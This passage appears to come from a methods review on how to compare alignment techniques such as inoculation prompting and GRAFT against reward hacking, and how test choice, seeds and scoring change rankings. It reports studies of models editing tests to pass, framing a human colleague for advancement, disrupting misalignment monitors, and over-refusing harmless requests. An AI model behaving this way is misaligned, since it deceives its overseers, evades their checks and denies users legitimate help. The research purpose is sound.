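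The December benchmark and *Countdown-Code* differ in their tasks, model, prompt wording, and whether the model had seen hacks in fine-tuning before reinforcement learning began. The last difference could matter a great deal. Qwen3-4B hacked or tried to hack in only 0.09% of its answers before training, so an inoculation prompt had to bring out a behaviour the model hardly ever showed. The fine-tuned Qwen2.5 7B had already seen examples of hacking.

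*Inoculation Adapters* (2026) supports this suspicion. It reports that inoculation prompts often failed to elicit the unwanted behaviour, possibly because the untrained model refused harmful requests. It also cites earlier work in which prompts that elicited more of the behaviour inoculated better against it. A fair comparison between environments should therefore report how often the starting model misbehaves when given the inoculation prompt.

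A crossed experiment could test both models in both environments with no remedy, a penalty and inoculation prompting, which would take 120 runs with ten seeds per condition. Either both models or neither would need to be fine-tuned on hacks beforehand, and the experimenters would have to choose the inoculation prompts by the same rule throughout. If inoculation did well with only one model, and did so in both environments, the difference would be due to the starting model.

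Ward and colleagues have already run one comparison that changes little besides the environment. They kept the same model, remedies and training settings, but made hacking impossible on half of the prompts and said in those prompts that the model could not edit the tests. Inoculation prompting now matched GRAFT on both hacking and honest performance, and all the methods solved about the same share of puzzles. This is probably because a model can keep practising the honest task on the prompts that don't allow hacks, even if it always hacks the rest.

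This turned GRAFT's clear lead into a tie, which isn't a ranking reversal but would still change the choice of technique. Inoculation prompting needs no extra neurons or monitor during training, so a developer whose environments have loopholes in only some tasks might reasonably prefer it. GRAFT's original lead may also be slightly too large, because Ward and colleagues tuned the learning rate for GRAFT and the penalty but not for inoculation prompting.

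The wording of the prompt can matter as much as the environment. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) tested two inoculation prompts on models whose fine-tuning could lead them to identify as Hitler. Without inoculation, the models gave misaligned answers to 11% of a set of general questions. The first prompt cut this to 6% and the second to 2%. But when the test included certain instructions, models trained with the second prompt gave misaligned answers up to 13% of the time, so a plain test may not show which prompt will work better in use.

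The clearest reversal is between two versions of inoculation. An ordinary inoculation prompt is in plain English, so any user of the finished model can type it and bring the unwanted behaviour back. Africa and Holmes replaced it with a new token, an invented word that the model learns beforehand and the developers remove before release. They compared this with an English prompt on three models of about 30 billion parameters, with three seeds each, using only fine-tuning and no reinforcement learning. The table shows how much of the unwanted behaviour appeared when someone typed the English prompt or a close variant into the finished model, with the result for the English prompt first and the new token second. Lower is better.

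| Behaviour | Qwen | Gemma | OLMo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misaligned answers after training on reward hacks (%) | 14.7 / 1.6 | 7.5 / 3.4 | 4.0 / 0.0 |
| Writing code that fits only the visible tests (%) | 75.6 / 29.7 | 80.1 / 73.7 | 80.9 / 10.4 |
| Agreeing with a user's wrong answer (%) | 50.3 / 61.5 | not tested | 32.9 / 26.7 |
| Harassment (score out of 100) | 25.4 / 50.0 | 24.8 / 54.2 | 26.4 / 40.6 |

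The new token did better than the English prompt on reward hacks and worse on harassment with all three models. Three seeds are few, but a gap of 14 to 29 points in the same direction on three models is unlikely to be chance. The new token's training also included a larger set of clean examples, but these don't explain the reversal. When Africa and Holmes gave the English prompt the same examples, its harassment score on Qwen hardly changed, from 25.4 to 24.6. On agreeing with wrong answers, the English prompt was better on Qwen and the new token was better on OLMo.

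In tests without the English prompt, the two versions scored about the same on Qwen, with 16.9 and 15.4 for reward hacks and 18.2 and 20.2 for harassment. A developer who tested only ordinary use would have had little reason to prefer either version, and would have missed that the new token succeeded with reward hacks and failed with harassment.

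## Choosing the test tasks and the scoring set-up

Two teams can train the same models and still disagree about which technique won because they used different test tasks or scored the answers differently. A team can check for this fairly easily by running another test on its finished models, without retraining them.

OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* shows how much a result can depend on the test. Midtraining comes between general pretraining and the later training that turns a model into a useful assistant. The researchers made three versions of a model about the size of o4-mini. One was midtrained on 230,000 invented documents in which AI systems choose to behave well, another on the same number in which they choose to misbehave, and the third had no midtraining. All three then received the same reasoning training, with no safety training, and ended up about equally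 capable.

| Test | Order, most aligned first |
|---|---|
| Multiple-choice questions about AI systems tempted to misbehave | Good examples, no documents, bad examples |
| Chat: hard decisions that affect people's well-being | Bad examples, good examples, no documents |
| Chat: an opportunity for blackmail | Good examples, bad examples, no documents |
| Five other chat tests | Good and bad examples about equal, neither worse than no documents |
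| Agentic tasks, on average | No significant difference |

In agentic tasks the model acts over several steps, often with tools. A team that had only these tasks would see no reason to use the documents, while a team that had only the multiple-choice questions would recommend the good examples. But the documents had been written starting from some of those questions, so the test was close to checking the model on material it had already read. The gap between the versions was smaller on questions derived from a textbook.

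OpenAI trained each version only once, so the strange result on well-being may come from chance differences between training runs. The researchers suggest instead that reading about misalignment of either kind makes the subject more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour faster in later training. The disappointing agentic results may also be specific to these documents. *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (2026) cites work in which training on documents about a model's constitution improved its behaviour on held-out agentic tests, and the improvement could survive later reinforcement learning.

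### Chat, agents and averages

Chat tests can also make a technique look worse than it is for agents. Studies of chat models have found that further training on harmless data can erode safety. *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) tested for this effect on ToolEmu, a set of 144 multi-step tasks with simulated tools, and found that 84% of the gains from safety training survived later training for helpfulness. Part of the difference may be that the chat studies mostly measure whether a model complies with harmful requests, while this study measures harm that an agent causes without being asked to.

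In Anthropic's study of its own production training, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found that models that learned to hack their coding tasks went on to misbehave in unrelated situations, a pattern researchers call emergent misalignment. *Conditional misalignment* reports that later training from human feedback left one of the models misaligned only in certain contexts. *Shallow Beliefs* reports that inoculation prompting was the most reliable remedy the Anthropic team tried.

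Golechha, Black and Bloom (2026), in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, repeated the experiment with open models at the UK AI Security Institute. One of their most misaligned models, a 7-billion-parameter Olmo, gave misaligned answers to only 2.5% of general chat questions. It misbehaved 65% of the time in Frame Colleague, a test where a trading assistant can win a bigger role by inventing a compliance violation and blaming a human. Its overall score, an average over six tests, was 12.8%, and Frame Colleague accounts for 10.8 of those points.

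The average can also hide opposite rankings. Two other models in the same study had almost equal overall scores:

| Model | Overall | Frame Colleague | Monitor Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B | 4.0% | 18% | 1% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 4.1% | 4% | 18% |

In Monitor Disruption, the model can try to stop the launch of a system that would detect misalignment. Someone choosing between these two models would learn almost nothing from the overall score, and their choice would depend on which scenario they had tested. The same could happen when comparing two alignment techniques.

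Golechha and colleagues ran each prompt only once and found no clear benefit from inoculation prompting. Models trained with inoculation prompts even had the highest rates in both scenarios, Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption. *Shallow Beliefs* used the same scenarios, with five runs per condition on Llama 3.3 70B, and found that models that hacked under an inoculation prompt scored about the same as models that never learned to hack. The choice of scenarios is therefore probably not the main reason for the disagreement. The studies differed in their models, training environments and number of runs.

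Golechha and colleagues also replaced Anthropic's graders from the original study. Those graders worked well for Claude but had marked gibberish and confusion from open models as misalignment, so a technique that made a model less coherent could have appeared to make it less aligned.

### Asking a model and watching it

*Shallow Beliefs* reports a sharper reversal, between a test of a model's stated beliefs and a test of its behavior. The technique was meant to inoculate a model in advance, so that developers would not need special prompts during later training. The researchers trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 invented documents that presented reward hacking as an acceptable way to help developers find flaws. They then questioned the model, argued with it, and asked it to judge examples of its own hacking. By this test, the training worked, because the model approved of hacking much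 more than the original model did, even under pressure to change its position.

The model then learned to hack through reinforcement learning on 103 coding problems with deliberately wrong tests. The researchers measured misalignment by averaging eight scores from Petri, the automated auditor, with the scores from Frame Colleague and Monitor Disruption. Starting with the documents made misalignment worse than using no remedy, with scores of 0.37 to 0.55 compared with 0.25 to 0.36 (lower is better).

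The two ranges don't overlap, and the runs with documents did worse on all ten parts of the average, so the difference is unlikely to be due to chance. The documents had already increased misbehaviour in Monitor Disruption before the model learned to hack, but the difference remained statistically significant when that test was left out. It is less certain whether the result would hold for another model. A team that had stopped after the interviews, which were quite thorough, would have recommended the technique.

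### Test prompts that resemble the training data

Like inoculation prompting, other remedies may suppress bad behaviour on ordinary prompts but leave it intact on prompts that resemble the bad training data. *Conditional misalignment* tested this with GPT-4o and a data set of insecure code, which makes the model misbehave well outside coding. One remedy mixes harmless chat into the insecure code, and another trains on harmless chat afterwards. The researchers asked the same general questions twice, the second time telling the model to fill in a template and return the answer as a Python string.

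| Remedy | Misaligned answers, plain questions | Misaligned answers, Python format |
|---|---|---|
| 80% harmless chat mixed with 20% insecure code | below 0.4% | 22.3% |
| Insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | near zero | 0.41% |

The two remedies give almost the same results on the plain questions. In the Python format, the first remedy leaves more than 50 times as many misaligned answers as the second, which is training afterwards. The experiments did not match the amounts of harmless data, so they don't establish that training afterwards is better.

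The trigger need not involve code. In another experiment, a fifth of the training examples were fish recipes containing poison, and the rest were safe recipes without fish. The resulting model gave no misaligned answers to a user bored on a road trip, but 8.7% of its answers to a user bored on a fishing trip were misaligned.

Testers can look for such triggers by borrowing words and formats from the training data. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) reports that, in inoculated models, the prompts that brought back more of the suppressed behaviour also produced internal activations closer to those produced by the inoculation prompt. Testers of such models could therefore also start with the prompts whose activations are most similar to the inoculation prompt's.

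Techniques may have different triggers. The trigger for an inoculated model may be its own inoculation prompt, while the trigger for a model trained on mixed data may be a coding format. A test that includes only one of these triggers would favour the other technique. Collecting possible triggers for every technique and trying all of them on every model is safer. The weight each trigger deserves depends on how the model will be used, since Python formatting is routine for a coding assistant but rare for a model that answers questions about train times.

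### Prompt wording, sampling and scoring

Even with the questions fixed, somebody still has to decide how to put them to the model and how to turn its output into a score. Li, Fan and Zhuang (2026), in *SafetyRepro*, measured how often these decisions change which of two models comes out ahead. They tested three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters (Qwen 2.5, Mistral and Yi 1.5) on five benchmarks, and varied four things:

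- the wording of the prompt, in four versions
- whether the model always picks its most probable next token or samples with a little or a lot of randomness
- the number of worked examples in the prompt, which was 0, 3 or 5
- whether the score comes from the text that the model writes or from the probabilities it assigns to a fixed list of answers

Scoring by probability doesn't use random sampling, so there are 12 set-ups for probabilities and 36 for written answers, or 48 in all. CrowS-Pairs, one of the two social-bias benchmarks, allows only the 12 probability set-ups.

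For models A and B, let $N_A$ be the number of set-ups in which A scores strictly higher, $N_B$ the number in which B does, and $N$ the total. The rank-flip rate is

$$\rho = \frac{\min(N_A, N_B)}{N}$$

The rate is 0 if one model never loses and reaches its maximum of 0.5 when each model wins half the set-ups. If A wins 8 of 12 set-ups, B wins 3 and one is a tie, the rate is 3/12, or 0.25. The table gives the highest rate among the three pairs of models and how many of the six possible orderings of the three models appeared in at least one set-up.

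| Benchmark | What it measures | Highest rank-flip rate | Written answers only | Orderings that appeared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA | truthfulness | 0.479 | 0.361 | 5 |
| BBQ | social bias | 0.438 | 0.250 | 4 |
| ToxiGen | recognising implicit hate | 0.354 | 0.361 | 5 |
| XSTest | refusing harmless requests | 0.292 | 0.361 | 6 |
| CrowS-Pairs | social bias | 0.250 | not applicable | 3 |

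On TruthfulQA, 23 of the 48 set-ups went against the more common result for one pair of models. On XSTest, an evaluator could have obtained any of the six possible orderings of the three models by choosing the set-up, although one ordering appears only with the most random sampling.

Part of this instability comes from scoring both option probabilities and written answers, since a model may assign the right option the highest probability and still write something else. With probabilities alone, all 12 TruthfulQA set-ups gave the same ordering. The figures would fit a pair in which one model wins 23 of the 36 set-ups with written answers and the other wins the remaining 13 plus all 12 with probabilities, giving it a 25 to 23 lead. The scoring method would then decide which model won the majority. But the rate for written answers alone is 0.361, so the wording, sampling and worked examples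 also matter.

The rank-flip rate ignores the size of each win. TruthfulQA had 295 questions in this study, so a model can win a set-up by one question, or about a third of a percentage point, and two nearly equal models can have a high rate even if no set-up makes much difference. Anyone who reports the rate should also give the typical margin in each direction. Li and colleagues also compared models rather than alignment techniques, used compressed versions of small models, and drew only one sample of questions from each benchmark. Two versions of one model, trained with different techniques, might respond more similarly to a change of wording than two unrelated models do.

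The choice of evaluation software can also affect scores. Li and colleagues ran Qwen through three common evaluation packages with nominally the same settings, and its scores differed by up to 21.7 percentage points on TruthfulQA and 22.7 on BBQ. The packages presented and scored the answers differently, so scores from different packages are no easier to compare than scores from different environments.

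Scoring agents also means deciding whether to count what they say, what they try to do or what they achieve. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (2026) scores these separately. It found that giving a model working tools changed how safely it behaved even when the prompts stayed the same, and that external guardrails can prevent visible harm while the agent keeps attempting violations. If one technique stops an agent from attempting harm and another only blocks the attempts, a score based on outcomes would rank them equal until an attempt got past the block.

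### One task or a whole family

Even when a benchmark averages several tasks, its rankings depend on which tasks were chosen. In the SuperGLUE experiment described at the start, Dehghani and colleagues found that the places just below the winner were much less stable than first place. Almost 60 of the 70 selections of four tasks disagreed about the top three models. Readers can therefore learn very little from a paper's report of second place on such a benchmark.

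Even a single task usually stands for a family of similar ones. Jayawardana, Tang and colleagues (2022) studied this with traffic lights in *The Impact of Task Underspecification in Evaluating Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They compared four learned controllers with two simple, non-learning ones, using the average delay per vehicle. A score of 1 matches an untuned fixed timetable, and lower is better. At one intersection in Ingolstadt, Germany, the learned controller IPPO scored 0.84 and looked like a good choice.

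They then trained and tested every method separately on 164 intersections from Salt Lake City, weighting each by how common its type is. IPPO scored 1.7, the worst of the six, and both simple controllers beat all four learned ones. One of the simple controllers, a well-tuned timetable, had looked poor in the earlier comparison.

Comparisons of alignment techniques, like those in machine learning generally, often rest on narrow evidence. A coding environment with one loophole is a single member of a family of tasks that includes other loopholes, other kinds of problem, and versions in which cheating takes more steps. When developers tune a penalty or a reward on one member, the settings may not suit the others. Jayawardana and colleagues suspect this mismatch is one reason why learning sometimes failed on their variants of standard control tasks. They also found it hard to pick a small representative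 sample of a large family, because the learned methods' scores vary so much between members.

In the quadruped benchmark, the leading methods changed on held-out terrain, which shows that the choice of test can matter even when every method has trained on many variants.

### What happens when researchers optimise against the test

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents search for training methods to mitigate ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with jailbreaks. The agents ran on Claude Opus 4.8 and proposed 1,601 methods. For each failure, the agents tried to improve scores on three to five benchmarks, and the researchers held out another benchmark that the agents never saw. The researchers also used Petri to audit selected methods in conversations of one, three and five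 turns.

The score for each benchmark is the share of the possible improvement that a method achieves:

$$\text{closed} = \frac{\text{score} - \text{baseline}}{1 - \text{baseline}}$$

A technique's score on each benchmark is the share of the gap it closes between the untrained model's score and a perfect score of 1. Chen and colleagues combine the $n$ shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies them and takes the $n$th root. This choice can reverse a ranking. Suppose technique A closes 90% of the gap on two benchmarks and none on a third, and technique B closes 50% on all three. An ordinary average gives A 60% and B 50%, while the geometric mean gives A zero and B 50%. The geometric mean suits a developer who needs improvement everywhere, but one badly made benchmark can reduce a good technique's overall score to zero.

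For all ten failures, the method with the best score also beat the untrained model on the held-out benchmark. Gains carried over less reliably when the agents had only one benchmark to optimise. On prompt injection, where a model obeys instructions hidden in the data it is processing, their best method closed 70.9% of the gap on that benchmark. It closed only 2.0% on a second benchmark and −11.9% on a third, where the model got worse.

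Chen and colleagues repeated this on jailbreaks with three teams of agents, each optimising a different benchmark. In the three teams, the median agent's best method closed 69%, 24% and 79% of the gap on the team's own benchmark. When Chen and colleagues tested each team's winner on benchmarks the team had not used, the average change was within 0.03 of zero. Any of the three winners would have looked like a real advance in a paper that used only that team's benchmark.

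The jailbreak teams also showed why a test needs some harmless requests. On HarmBench, a benchmark of harmful requests, methods that made the model refuse too much closed 80% of the gap, compared with 29% for methods that passed a check for over-refusal. Without that check, the over-refusing methods would have ranked first. In the worst cases, the model complied with only 6% of harmless requests.

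Several benchmarks together can still disagree with an audit. In an additional experiment, Chen and colleagues let the agents train only methods that a judge considered novel. On sycophancy, the best novel method beat the best ordinary one on the benchmarks but did worse in the Petri audit, where it was barely better than the untrained model. On power seeking, the two were about equal on the benchmarks, but the novel method was far safer under Petri. The experiment included only one search for novel methods per failure, so it is weak evidence about novelty, but it shows that a good benchmark score can put two methods in the wrong order.

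The benchmarks were better at ruling out poor methods than at choosing among good ones. For deception, Chen and colleagues audited one method from the bottom of the leaderboard, one a tenth of the way up, one from the middle and one from the top. Petri scored them 8.1, 7.0, 5.4 and 5.7 on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is safer. The top method was no better than the middle one. The small models may have had little room left to improve, and four methods are too few to tell. Still, a team that can audit five methods should probably not use all five audits on minor variants of the leader.

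### Choosing the tests

Developers should start from the model's intended use when choosing test tasks. A team building a coding agent needs tests in which the model can edit files and run commands, and multiple-choice questions about honesty can only supplement these. If the model will also chat with the public, the team needs chat tests too, scored separately. If the techniques then rank differently on the two sets of tests, the team can choose the one that does better at the more important use, which it couldn't do from an average score.

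The tests for one failure should come from several families. Chen and colleagues accepted a benchmark only if it differed from the others in subject, data source, scorer or setting. They also read about 25 questions and 25 answers from each benchmark to check that the model was showing the failure rather than misunderstanding the question. To avoid floor and ceiling effects, they required the untrained model to score between 0.05 and 0.9.

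A held-out test should use new material but probe the same cause of failure. A model may lie because it is under pressure or because somebody told it to, and a remedy for the first kind of lying may not help with the second. If the held-out test covers only the second kind, a poor score doesn't show that the remedy failed to generalise. A separate test for the second kind is still worthwhile if such lying could occur in use.

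A held-out test also loses its independence once it helps to choose the winner. Chen and colleagues took the leading methods for each failure and used the held-out benchmark to pick one for the audits and for trials on larger models. They then treated that benchmark as part of the selection and Petri as the independent test. A team that tries fifty settings of each technique needs a second held-out test, but one is enough for a team that compares only two techniques with settings fixed in advance.

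Tests for side effects need enough questions to detect the losses that matter. Chen and colleagues rejected any method that clearly lowered a model's general abilities, but their test of instruction following had 200 questions, so a drop of less than about 11 points could pass. The reported methods lowered instruction-following scores on all ten failures, and by between 9.5 and 12 points on five of them. A developer who needs a model to follow instructions closely could have reason to prefer the second-place technique if the winner caused a loss of that size.

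The scoring set-up should also match the intended use. If people will read what the model writes, the main score should come from written answers generated with the product's sampling settings. The team can then rerun the finished models with a few other reasonable prompt wordings and settings and calculate the rank-flip rate for the two techniques. It should fix the list of set-ups before seeing any results, because a team that chooses afterwards can often find one in which its favourite technique wins.

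## Running enough trials and judging whether a ranking holds

Rescoring finished models can show how much a ranking depends on the test. Measuring how much it depends on luck in training requires more training runs, which are usually the most expensive part of a comparison.

### How many seeds

Suppose a remedy for reward hacking fails in 40% of training runs. The chance of seeing no failures is $0.6^3 = 0.22$ with three seeds and $0.6^{10} = 0.006$ with ten. At 95% confidence, three runs without a failure rule out only failure rates above 63%, and ten rule out rates above 26%.

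Comparing two remedies takes more runs. If remedy A fails 20% of the time and remedy B 40%, then with three seeds each, A will come out ahead 54% of the time and B 15%, with ties otherwise. With ten seeds each, B still comes out ahead about one time in ten. A team that wants an 80% chance of a statistically significant result needs about 80 runs of each remedy. Large differences take far fewer runs to detect. If every run hacks under one remedy and none under the other, four seeds each are enough for significance (p = 0.03), but three are not (p = 0.10).

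Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2018) found this problem in simulated robotics. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, they ran TRPO, an older relative of PPO, ten times on a simulated cheetah, changing only the seed, and averaged the runs in two groups of five. A t-test on the two resulting learning curves gave p = 0.0016. That probably overstates the evidence for a difference, because the test covered the whole of both curves and neighbouring points on a curve are not independent. Even so, the curves were far enough apart that a reader who saw them under different names would have concluded that one algorithm was better.

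The same thing happens with language models, though the gaps are usually smaller. *When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) compares GRPO with Cue-GRPO, a variant that shifts credit towards rarer correct solutions, on competition mathematics. Pass@k is the percentage of problems for which at least one of k answers is right.

| Seed | Cue-GRPO, pass@1 | GRPO, pass@1 | Cue-GRPO, pass@256 | GRPO, pass@256 |
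|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.3 | 8.4 | 46.7 | 43.3 |
| 42 | 8.6 | 7.6 | 52.2 | 47.8 |
| 123 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 46.7 | 44.4 |

The main experiment used seed 42, the only one of the three seeds on which Cue-GRPO wins at pass@1. Its average lead there is 0.1 points, which is no evidence that it is better. At pass@256 it wins on every seed by at least 2.3 points, so that result is much more believable.

### Training noise and test noise

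Some of the noise comes from testing, so adding seeds is not always the best use of the budget. *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations* (2026) tested the same robot-arm policies twice on the same ten object positions. The two success counts differed by 2 out of 10 on average, and a third of the positions had a different outcome the second time.

*Memory or a Clock?* (2026) compares networks with and without memory in a grid world, and works out whether variation between training runs or between repeated tests of the same network adds more noise. Detecting a true gap of 5 points in final success takes 43 seeds with one test per run. Testing each run three times only lowers that to 36, because most of the variation is a real difference between the trained networks. Detecting a 10-point difference in the share of runs that learn the skill at all takes 93 seeds with one test per run, but 46 with three.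 The count of runs that hacked is a similar all-or-nothing measure, though retesting helps it less if each model hacks nearly always or nearly never.

The error bars in papers often cover only the uncertainty from using a limited sample of test questions. When *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) repeated the same fine-tuning recipe with different seeds, the variation between runs was about twice as large as that uncertainty. The result of a single run may therefore be far less certain than its narrow error bar suggests. *What Broke & Why* (2026) accepts a single seed for measuring a property of one model over many prompts, but not for claiming that a training method improves results.

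*LODESTAR* (2026), which uses reinforcement learning to improve how a question-answering system selects its answers, compares its gain with the variation between runs. Repeating a run with the same seed changed the score by 0.001, and scores across different seeds had a standard deviation of 0.005. The method gained 0.019 over the baseline. It also beat the baseline on all five data sets with each of the three seeds, so the gain is unlikely to be luck.

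### When two environments disagree

Suppose technique A is truly better than technique B in two environments, and its lead in each equals one standard error of the measured gap. B would then come out ahead in each comparison 16% of the time, and the two environments would produce different winners 27% of the time. In those cases, the ranking would seem to reverse between environments even though A is better in both.

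To claim a reversal, a researcher should compute a confidence interval for the gap between the techniques in each environment, and the two intervals should lie on opposite sides of zero. A clear win in one environment and a tie in the other is not enough. Searching through many variants also produces false positives. If the techniques truly perform the same in twenty independent variants, there is a 64% chance that at least one variant shows a significant gap at the 5% level. Researchers should retest a reversal found this way with new seeds before relying on it.

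Running both techniques with the same seeds and subtracting the scores within each pair can narrow the intervals, because it removes luck that affects both, such as an awkward order of problems. In *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), VEPO beat GRPO at pass@32 by 1.2 to 1.4 points on each of three paired seeds with a 7-billion-parameter model. Its lead over a third method, AEPO, was 0.4 points, with an interval from −0.3 to 1.1. That interval includes zero, so the paper is right to call VEPO competitive with AEPO rather than better.

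A comparison may also be clear on one measure and not on another. *QLPO* (2026) reports that its method's accuracy lead over GRPO on the larger of two models, 69.0% against 68.7%, was within the seed noise, but that the method's answers were 27% shorter.

### Unequal tuning

Extra seeds can't correct a comparison that favours one technique from the start. Giving every technique the same settings can be unfair, because settings that suit one can ruin another's results. Henderson and colleagues tried TRPO and PPO with two sizes of policy network.

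| Robot | Network layers | TRPO | PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 64 and 64 units | 2,674 | 2,790 |
| Hopper | 400 and 300 units | 2,980 | 61 |
| Cheetah | 64 and 64 units | 1,939 | 2,201 |
| Cheetah | 400 and 300 units | 1,791 | −1,180 |

PPO's leads with the small network are within the noise, but TRPO wins by thousands of points with the large one. Someone who had given both algorithms the large network would have concluded that PPO hardly works. The choice of code matters too. These TRPO scores come from its original code, and a later implementation scored only 205 on the cheetah with the small network.

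*OR Else* (2026), which proposes a change to PPO and GRPO for language models, acknowledges that its comparisons used shared settings and three seeds. A fairer comparison gives each technique the same number of tuning attempts, over a range of settings that suits it, on tasks not used in the final test. The inventors' technique still has some advantage, because they will have spent months adjusting it beforehand.

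### Unequal compute and stopping times

*Baseline-Free Policy Optimization for Neural Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) applied GRPO to planning delivery routes and similar problems. After 100 rounds of training (epochs), GRPO found better solutions than two other learning methods, POMO and REINFORCE, on all four benchmarks. But GRPO makes eight times as many updates per epoch. With equal updates, it came within 1.6% of POMO but did not beat it. REINFORCE also beat GRPO's result on the larger delivery problem when it was trained for 800 epochs.

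Equal compute can mean several things. In the quadruped benchmark, Gilewicz and colleagues gave every method a billion simulated steps on the Go1 robot. ACCEL trained its controller on only 786 million of these and used the rest to score new terrain. PAIRED, which trains a second controller to help it choose terrain, simulated another billion steps that did not count towards its limit. Alignment techniques also use compute that a comparison can miss, such as calls to a monitor or the training of a critic. Reporting both the number of updates and the total compute lets readers judge the techniques by whichever limit they face.

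The choice of when to stop training can also decide which method wins, as it could in the experiment that trained a model through debate. Some papers compare each method at its peak. *Why Sample What You Can Enumerate?* (2026) does this for several versions of a method that teaches a model to select tools for genetics questions. All the versions peaked at the third epoch, which the researchers had picked using separate development data, and one version then collapsed much further than the others. Comparing peaks makes sense if developers will be able to recognise the peak and stop there. They often can't when a model is reward hacking, because the proxy reward keeps rising and nobody can measure the true reward. In that case, the score at a stopping time fixed in advance is a better guide to the performance they will get.

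### The best of many attempts

Henderson and colleagues point out that papers had often reported only the best few of several runs, which inflates the scores. If scores vary between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, the best of three runs will be about 1.7 points above the true average, and the best of ten about 3.1. A team that tries ten versions of its own technique and one of its rival's can therefore expect a lead of about 3 points even if all eleven are equally good.

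Selecting the worst cases causes the opposite bias. Gilewicz and colleagues simulated 2,000 terrains on which a robot always had a 50% chance of success, with four attempts on each. When they picked the worst quarter of the terrains and scored them on the same attempts, the success rate appeared to be 19%. When they picked the terrains using one set of attempts and scored them on another, it was 49%. The same precaution works for tuning. Researchers can choose the settings with some seeds, then retrain the chosen version with new ones.

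### Ways to summarise many runs

The interquartile mean is the average of the middle half of the scores, pooled across seeds and tasks. *Stabilizing Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning from Pixels* (2022) uses it because a few extreme runs can't distort it. In a safety comparison, though, the extreme runs may be the ones that matter. If six of eight runs never hack and two always do, the mean hacking rate is 25%, but the interquartile mean is 0%.

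A stratified bootstrap estimates how uncertain such a summary is. For each task, a program draws runs at random from the actual results, allowing repeats, until it has as many as before. It then recalculates the summary. It does this thousands of times and uses the middle 95% of the results as the interval. *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (2021) recommends this method but warns that the intervals are too narrow with three runs. For example, if the remedy that fails 40% of the time happens not to fail in any of its three runs, every redrawn sample also contains no failures, and the interval for its failure rate is zero to zero.

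The probability of improvement is the chance that a random run of one technique beats a random run of another on the same task, with ties counting as half. It measures how reliably one technique wins, so readers also need the scores to see by how much. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) reports three runs each of GRPO and VC-PPO, a version of PPO. On the AIME 2024 mathematics competition, GRPO scored 26.5, 24.2 and 24.6, and VC-PPO scored 25.8, 27.5 and 25.2. VC-PPO wins seven of the nine possible pairings, so its probability of improvement is 0.78. On the average of six benchmarks, it wins all nine pairings, although its mean lead is only 0.9 points.

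Rank correlation compares two whole rankings. Spearman's version, for $n$ techniques without ties, is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum_i d_i^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

where $d_i$ is the number of places that technique $i$ moves between the rankings. It is 1 for identical orders and −1 for opposite ones. If the top two of fourteen techniques change places, the correlation is still 0.996, so a high value doesn't mean that the winner stayed the same.

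### Four variants with different winners

Suppose that a team tests three techniques on four variants of an environment and gets these scores.

| | Variant 1 | Variant 2 | Variant 3 | Variant 4 | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 90 | 88 | 40 | 42 | 65 |
| B | 70 | 70 | 66 | 66 | 68 |
| C | 72 | 60 | 70 | 50 | 63 |

The winner depends on how the team combines the scores.

| What the team wants to know | How to combine the scores | Result |
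|---|---|---|
| Which technique is most often the best? | Count the variants each one wins | A, with 2 of 4 |
| Which does best if all the variants are equally common? | Mean | B, with 68 |
| Which is safest if the worst variant may occur? | Lowest score | B, with 66 |
| Which does best in middling conditions? | Interquartile mean | B, with 68; A and C tie at 65 |
| Which beats its rivals most often, by any margin? | Average place | Three-way tie |
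| Which most often reaches a high standard? | Share of scores above 80 | A, with 2 of 4 |

If the team leaves out the third variant, A's mean rises to 73.3, B's to 68.7, and A leads. If it leaves out the first variant instead, A's mean falls to 56.7 and A comes last. B comes first or second whichever variant is left out. The ranking also depends on how the variants are weighted. If the first two are equally common in use and the other two make up the rest, A beats B on average only when the first two together account for more than 57% of cases.

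A developer who knows that deployment will look like variants 1 and 2 should choose A. One who doesn't know what to expect, or who worries that somebody will steer the model into its weakest variant, has good reason to prefer B. The team should set the rule for choosing between techniques in advance, along with the list of test set-ups.

If each score has a standard error of 4 points, the gap between A and B in a single variant has a standard error of 5.7. A's 20-point lead in the first variant and B's 26-point lead in the third are both much larger than that, so the reversal is real. B's overall lead of 3 points has a standard error of 2.8 and could easily be chance.

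Rankings on real benchmarks also depend on the rule used to combine task results. *VOTE'N'RANK* (Rofin, Mikhailov and colleagues, 2022) treated each task as a voter and ranked language models with five voting rules. On the language benchmark GLUE, all five rules chose the same leader as the ordinary average, but the human baseline rose by up to 13 places. On its successor, SuperGLUE, three of the five rules chose a different leader. One rule's ranking had a Kendall correlation of −0.5 with the ranking by average (this measure compares how two rankings order each pair of systems). Much of that disagreement may come from ties, because this rule could not separate 17 of the 22 systems.

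### Evidence that rankings can be stable

On the mildest random terrain in the quadruped benchmark, four of the five robots ranked the fourteen methods similarly, with Spearman correlations between pairs of robots from 0.53 to 0.86. The ranking on one of these robots was therefore a fairly good guide to the ranking on the other three. Spot's ranking correlated negatively with the others, from −0.61 to −0.28. The methods' scores on Spot were close together, so part of this difference could be noise. But some of it is real, because PAIRED+BiBC came first on every set of terrain for Spot and succeeded on only 0.2% of the random terrain for Go2.

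Language models provide similar evidence. *Correctness vs Efficiency* (2026) trained coding models with three sets of tests, using three seeds for each. In the 7-billion-parameter models, the three set-ups ranked in the same order for every seed. The average scores in *Bringing Value Models Back* were also much steadier than those on single benchmarks. On AIME 2024, GRPO led VC-PPO in the original runs but trailed by 1.1 points once the paper averaged three seeds.

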